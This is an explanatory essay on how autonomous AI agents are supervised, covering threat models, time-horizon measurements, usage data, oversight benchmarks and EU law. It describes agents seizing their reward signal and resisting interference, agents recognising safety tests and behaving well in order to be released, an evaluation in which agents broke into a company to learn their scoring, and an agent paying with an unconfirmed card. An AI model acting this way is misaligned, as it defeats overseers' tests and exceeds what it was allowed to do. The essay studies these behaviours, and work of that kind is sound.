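"Regulating advanced artificial agents" defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to serve a given goal better over a long horizon. Michael Cohen, a co-author, said on the Center for AI Policy podcast that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons are the central example. He added that some long-term planning agents would be "magnificent", but he worries that nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control but would decline to.

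Cohen's argument starts from the reward signal that a reinforcement learning agent learns from, and doesn't rely on random goals. A sufficiently capable agent might get control of that signal and set it to the maximum. Its main incentive would then be to prevent interference. The risk of interference never falls to zero, so the agent could always use more energy and resources to reduce it further.

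Cohen limits this conclusion to agents that form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and seek out information when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. The agents must also consider it possible that tampering with their reward would benefit them, be able to test this with little loss, and have some possible way to take control. Cohen makes no claim about how likely people are to build such an agent.

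Such an agent is hard to test safely. If developers give it a real chance to escape, it may escape. They can simulate the chance instead, but a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well so that it will be released into the real world.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that an agent is safe if dangerous agents can recognise the test. If an agent has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous agents and passes all the safe ones, a pass lowers that chance to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. If every dangerous agent recognises the test and passes, the chance remains 20%. Cohen warns that a test could work for years on agents that can't recognise it and then fail on the first one that can.

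Part of this problem already exists, since Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that its shop was a simulation. But the dilemma assumes that testers can judge an agent only by its behaviour. If researchers could reliably read an agent's plans from its network, they could learn something even from a fake opportunity. They can't yet, and even Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method fails on most prompts.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, stresses that they want these rules in place before problems arise. In the interview, Cohen said that the law would need proxies for an agent's capability, and that governments should relax the ban once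 scientists can show which agents are safe. He accepted that the ban would also block some harmless systems.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that regulators rely too much on the scale of computation as a proxy for potential harm, because an agent's abilities may come mainly from the computing it does while it works. He would instead regulate agents by how autonomously they operate. Unlike a limit on training computation, this would distinguish a model in a chat window from the same model in a loop that carries out its commands.

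Some researchers are also looking for designs that avoid the problem. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and counts only the rewards it gets before the door opens. This is like keeping the horizon below six hours in the off-switch example. But such an agent can't interact quickly with the outside economy. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest that a system called Scientist AI could be a safer path than generalist agents.

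### Trained agents and normal technology

Most agents are far from optimal planners. Turner and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a lottery. Some policy would have a person pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. They therefore also define power relative to the policies an agent can actually find. A robot can't benefit from disabling a switch if it can't work out how to do it, and the chat models in Anthropic's tests couldn't even steer a robot around an office.

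Training also affects which steps an agent considers. Cohen described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, because most of their ability came from imitating human text. An agent that imitates people will mostly take steps that people would take. This is less reassuring now that developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

An agent can take a harmful instrumental step without being an optimal planner. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently in large part to find out how the evaluation would score them, according to an investigation by METR. The incident fits the first two steps of the argument, but it isn't evidence of a general drive for power.

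Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think that people can control it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. On their view, an organisation will give an agent important work only after it has proved reliable on less important tasks, so an agent that pursued its goal without common sense would fail long before it had much power.

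This is a strong reply to stories in which a badly designed agent suddenly controls a factory. It is weaker against Cohen's testing problem, because an agent that recognises what is at stake could do well at minor jobs and behave differently later. Competition might also push companies to skip some of the early stages. How quickly people are handing over work is easier to study than either possibility.

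### How long agents work alone

The most widely cited measure comes from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs. To estimate the horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve,

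p = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns the result into a probability. When t = h, p is 1/2.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. After re-estimating the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

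A 16-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person 16 hours. The agent may finish much sooner, so the figure doesn't show how long it works alone. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also acknowledges that all the original tasks involved software or research. Mythos Preview, which may handle 16-hour programming tasks, nearly always failed at simple kitchen jobs when it controlled a robot arm directly.

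Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what people let agents do. It covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes. The threshold then fell slightly, perhaps because many new users had joined. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models available at the time, was nearly five hours.

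The two measures aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that users were learning to trust the tool or giving it harder work. Data from Anthropic's staff support this. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The evidence is limited to programmers at the company that makes the product.

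New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were probably still watching.

This gradual change is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But among Anthropic's business customers and other developers who connect to its models directly, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

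Most of these actions could do little harm. In a sample of 998,481, nearly half involved software engineering, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether some took place in simulations or whether a customer's staff checked the results later.

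## How people supervise an agent that is carrying out a plan

Checking a chatbot's answer before using it is usually enough, because nothing has happened yet and the reader can ignore a bad answer. An agent's actions, however, take effect while it is still working.

Suppose someone asks a household robot to clean a bathroom sink. The robot proposes to spray the sink with limescale remover, wait five minutes, then rinse and wipe it. The person approves. After the wait, the robot sees a stain and decides to try bleach before rinsing. Many limescale removers are acidic, and bleach mixed with acid gives off poisonous chlorine gas.

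Either product would have been fine alone, so checking each step separately wouldn't reveal the danger. The plan the person approved also didn't include bleach, which the robot added later in response to what it saw. Some of the effects are permanent, because nobody can undo breathing in the gas or restore the colour of a towel splashed with bleach.

Reading the agent's report afterwards may not help much either. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use computers for long tasks, includes a request to book theatre seats for a group of colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the group itself and completed the booking with a payment method that nobody had confirmed. A safe agent would have asked before booking. The test uses the whole record of an agent's actions because the final answer may not show where the agent made an unsafe commitment.

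### Approving the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people check an agent's plan before the agent starts work. The researchers recruited people online to work with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, and analysed results from 248 of them after excluding those who failed attention checks or wrote unusually poor plans. The six tasks, all simulated, were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

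The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

| Could edit the plan | Could correct actions | Participants | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 63 | 54% |
| No | Yes | 64 | 53% |
| Yes | No | 61 | 47% |
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 56% |

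These overall differences were not statistically significant, so giving people more control didn't reliably improve the results.

Three of the original plans were sound and three were flawed. The currency plan, for instance, put two transactions into one step, so the assistant would carry out only one of them. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, the group averages work out at about 87% trust for both flawed and sound plans, so their trust was almost no guide to whether a plan was right.

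He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Editing helped with the currency task, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it made the three sound plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. People who could edit plans also found the work more mentally demanding and felt less confident about the plans.

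Even when the plan had the top rating, about a third of the tasks went wrong, mostly because the assistant filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. For the trip to Japan, it often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3–6% of participants got the right result when they couldn't correct its actions, compared with 22–23% when they could.

GPT-3.5 was already old when the study appeared. Newer models would make fewer of these mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily be better at finding the ones that remain. The participants also had little to lose, since their bonus was only five pence for each good plan or correct result. They might have read more carefully if the assistant had been moving their own savings.

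The study suggests that many people wouldn't notice if the robot's plan for the sink left out the rinsing. A program that checks plans, like the critics in LLM-Modulo, could catch the omission every time, but only if someone had given it a rule about mixing cleaning products.

### Watching the work

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action before it runs. As they gain experience, many instead let it work and interrupt when necessary, so both automatic approval and interruptions become more common. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, since someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt.

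That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people missed. People also didn't always interrupt to prevent harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Watching an agent also requires knowledge of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and each instruction led to about ten actions. Sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15% of the time for experts in the task and 4% of the time for novices. Claude rated both the expertise and the outcomes, but the comparison accounted for the kind of work and its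 estimated value.

Someone who doesn't know that bleach reacts with acid could watch the robot the whole time and see nothing wrong. Programmers also have the advantage, which Anthropic acknowledges, of being able to test and review code before releasing it. When a robot spills something, the spill has already happened by the time anyone can review it.

Reaching the goal is poor evidence that a robot acted safely, so its supervisor also needs to watch how it gets there. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for the physical world, cites a study of robot control policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks but acted unsafely in 18–28% of attempts. In another set of simulated tasks, 38–56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tested language models planning for simulated robots, GPT-5 had the highest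 success rate, but 41% of its runs were both successful and unsafe. These figures come from tests, so they don't predict how often accidents would happen in a home.

Software can do some of the supervision. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses an automatic reviewer to check actions that its simpler rules don't cover. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. These figures come from the company and don't measure how often the reviewer lets a harmful action through.

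### Stopping, correcting and asking for help

Stopping a robot safely can take more than freezing its motors. If it freezes while tipping a bottle of bleach, the bleach keeps pouring, so it should turn the bottle upright first. But if its arm is about to hit someone, it should stop at once.

In Google's Gemini Robotics system, part of this job falls to the orchestrator. Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for how safely an orchestrator does this. It tests four abilities, which would matter in the bathroom too:

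| What the benchmark tests | What it could mean in the bathroom |
|---|---|
| Refusing tasks that break operating rules | The robot won't put bleach on top of limescale remover |
| Intervening when hardware fails or a person is in danger | It stops when a child reaches into the sink |
| Keeping the controller away from tasks it probably can't do | It doesn't try to force open a childproof cap |
| Asking for help when an instruction or scene is unclear | It asks which of two unlabelled bottles to use |

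Google also tested whether its robots stop for people. Hansen and Xu report that the ER 2 orchestrator halted a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models on benchmarks for detecting people and following safety instructions.

Google ran these comparisons itself, and beating an earlier model doesn't show that a robot is safe to stand near. A robot that fails to stop one time in 100 might rank first on a benchmark and still injure someone within a week. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot therefore still needs conventional protection, such as an emergency stop that works even if the model fails to detect a person.

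Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* says users can also redirect a robot in everyday language while it works. This is convenient, but a correction also changes the plan and could make it unsafe. For example, telling a cleaning robot to "try something stronger" could lead it to use bleach.

*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025), another benchmark for household planning, comes from LG Electronics and has 150 tasks with separate goals for success and safety. In one, the agent has to make toast, put it on a plate and also switch the toaster off. Thirty of the tasks contain harmful instructions that the agent should not follow.

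The table shows GPT-4.1 Mini's results, in per cent, on the two parts of the benchmark. The first part has 100 tasks, including all the harmful instructions, and the second has 50.

| Method | First part: success | First part: safety | Second part: success | Second part: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | 10 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Step by step | 42 | 24 | 60 | 58 |
| ReAct loop | 47 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
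| ReAct loop with a critic | 54 | 38 | 78 | 74 |

Acting step by step helped a lot, and so did criticism from a stronger model, GPT-4.1. But the agent received this criticism after an attempt and then tried again, which is possible in a simulator. In a real bathroom, the first attempt may already have filled the room with gas.

When Sadhu and colleagues removed the written safety guidelines, the ReAct agent's safety rate on the second part fell from 60% to 28%. With the critic, it fell only from 74% to 70%. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model, well behind the best of 2026, so the absolute scores are less informative than the differences between methods.

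Agents have also been bad at refusing dangerous requests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents in one household test rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In another, even models that perceived their surroundings well almost never refused. Most of this research uses household simulators, which leave out much of what happens in a real home.

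An agent would be much easier to supervise if it asked for help at the right moment. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 35% of its pauses it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. The agent's question also needs to include the relevant facts. If a robot asks "May I use bleach?" without mentioning that there is still limescale remover in the sink, a person might agree without realizing that the mixture can release toxic gas.

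### Five roles for the person

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. Their five levels run from a person who directs the work to one who only observes it:

| Level | Person's role | How the work is divided | Example with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person directs and the agent helps on request | The person tells the robot when to spray and when to rinse |
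| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and either can take over | The person cleans the mirror while the robot cleans the sink |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for advice and preferences | The robot asks which product suits the sink |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or a step is risky | The robot asks before it opens the bleach |
| 5 | Observer | The agent doesn't ask, but the person can watch and stop it | The robot cleans the whole bathroom by itself |

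The levels describe how people use an agent, so a very capable agent can still work at level 1. The same robot could work at level 5 when it wipes a mirror and at level 4 when it handles chemicals.

Level 4 seems a sensible compromise, provided somebody identifies the risky steps. If the developers leave this to the robot, and the robot doesn't recognise that bleach is dangerous here, it won't ask. A fixed rule to ask before using bleach would be more reliable, although it wouldn't cover a dangerous product that nobody had thought of.

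### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the AI Act. It applies only to AI systems the law classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants and some safety components of regulated products. A cleaning robot isn't automatically classed as high-risk.

Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, which would rule out a robot that freezes while pouring bleach.

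Under Article 14, these people should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A warning alone may not be enough, as shown by the participants who trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

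The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, has more specific rules for machines that drive themselves, such as driverless forklifts. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a "supervisory function" that sends information to a supervisor, who may be elsewhere. This information must give a complete and accurate view of how the machine is working and moving, and warn of dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor can use the function to stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position, but not to give it a new job. The regulation excludes many electrical household appliances, so it might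 not cover a robot sold for cleaning bathrooms.

Both laws are mainly concerned with whether a person can understand what is happening and intervene in time. International AI safety guidance has taken up the same concerns. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles.

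### What frequent approval costs

Asking for approval is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of asking:

p × c × H > k.

Here p is the chance that the step is harmful, c is the chance that the person notices, H is the cost of the harm and k is the cost of the person's time. If a person's time is worth €18 an hour and each request takes ten seconds, k is €0.05. The other numbers in this table are also made up:

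| Step | Chance of harm | Cost of the harm | Value of approval if people notice 80% of problems | Value if they notice 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the mirror | 1 in 10,000 | €20 | €0.0016 | €0.0002 |
| Use a cleaning chemical | 1 in 200 | €500 | €2.00 | €0.25 |

Asking a person to approve the wiping takes more time than it saves, however attentive the person is. Asking them to approve the chemical is worth the time even if they aren't paying much attention, but much more so if they are. If 40 requests per bathroom lead people to click "yes" without reading, the unnecessary requests make the one about the chemical less useful. They also take nearly seven minutes, which is enough time for the person to clean the sink themselves.

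Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work down without necessarily making it safer. It wants regulators to focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company sells agents, so it benefits if they need fewer approvals, but the evidence from He and colleagues partly supports its position. Their participants were poor judges of whole plans, but were better at catching a bad choice in the trip to Japan, when they could see the particular itinerary the assistant had picked.

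Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would greatly reduce the number of requests, because only about one in 125 of the actions Anthropic studied appeared irreversible. If each instruction leads to ten actions, as in Claude Code, a person would have to approve an action about once every 12 instructions. A household robot would probably have to ask more often, because physical mistakes such as breaking a glass are harder to undo than deleting a line of code.

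Such a request should come just before the action, when the person can see the current situation. The person who approved the plan for the sink had no chance to object to the bleach, because the robot hadn't decided to use it yet.
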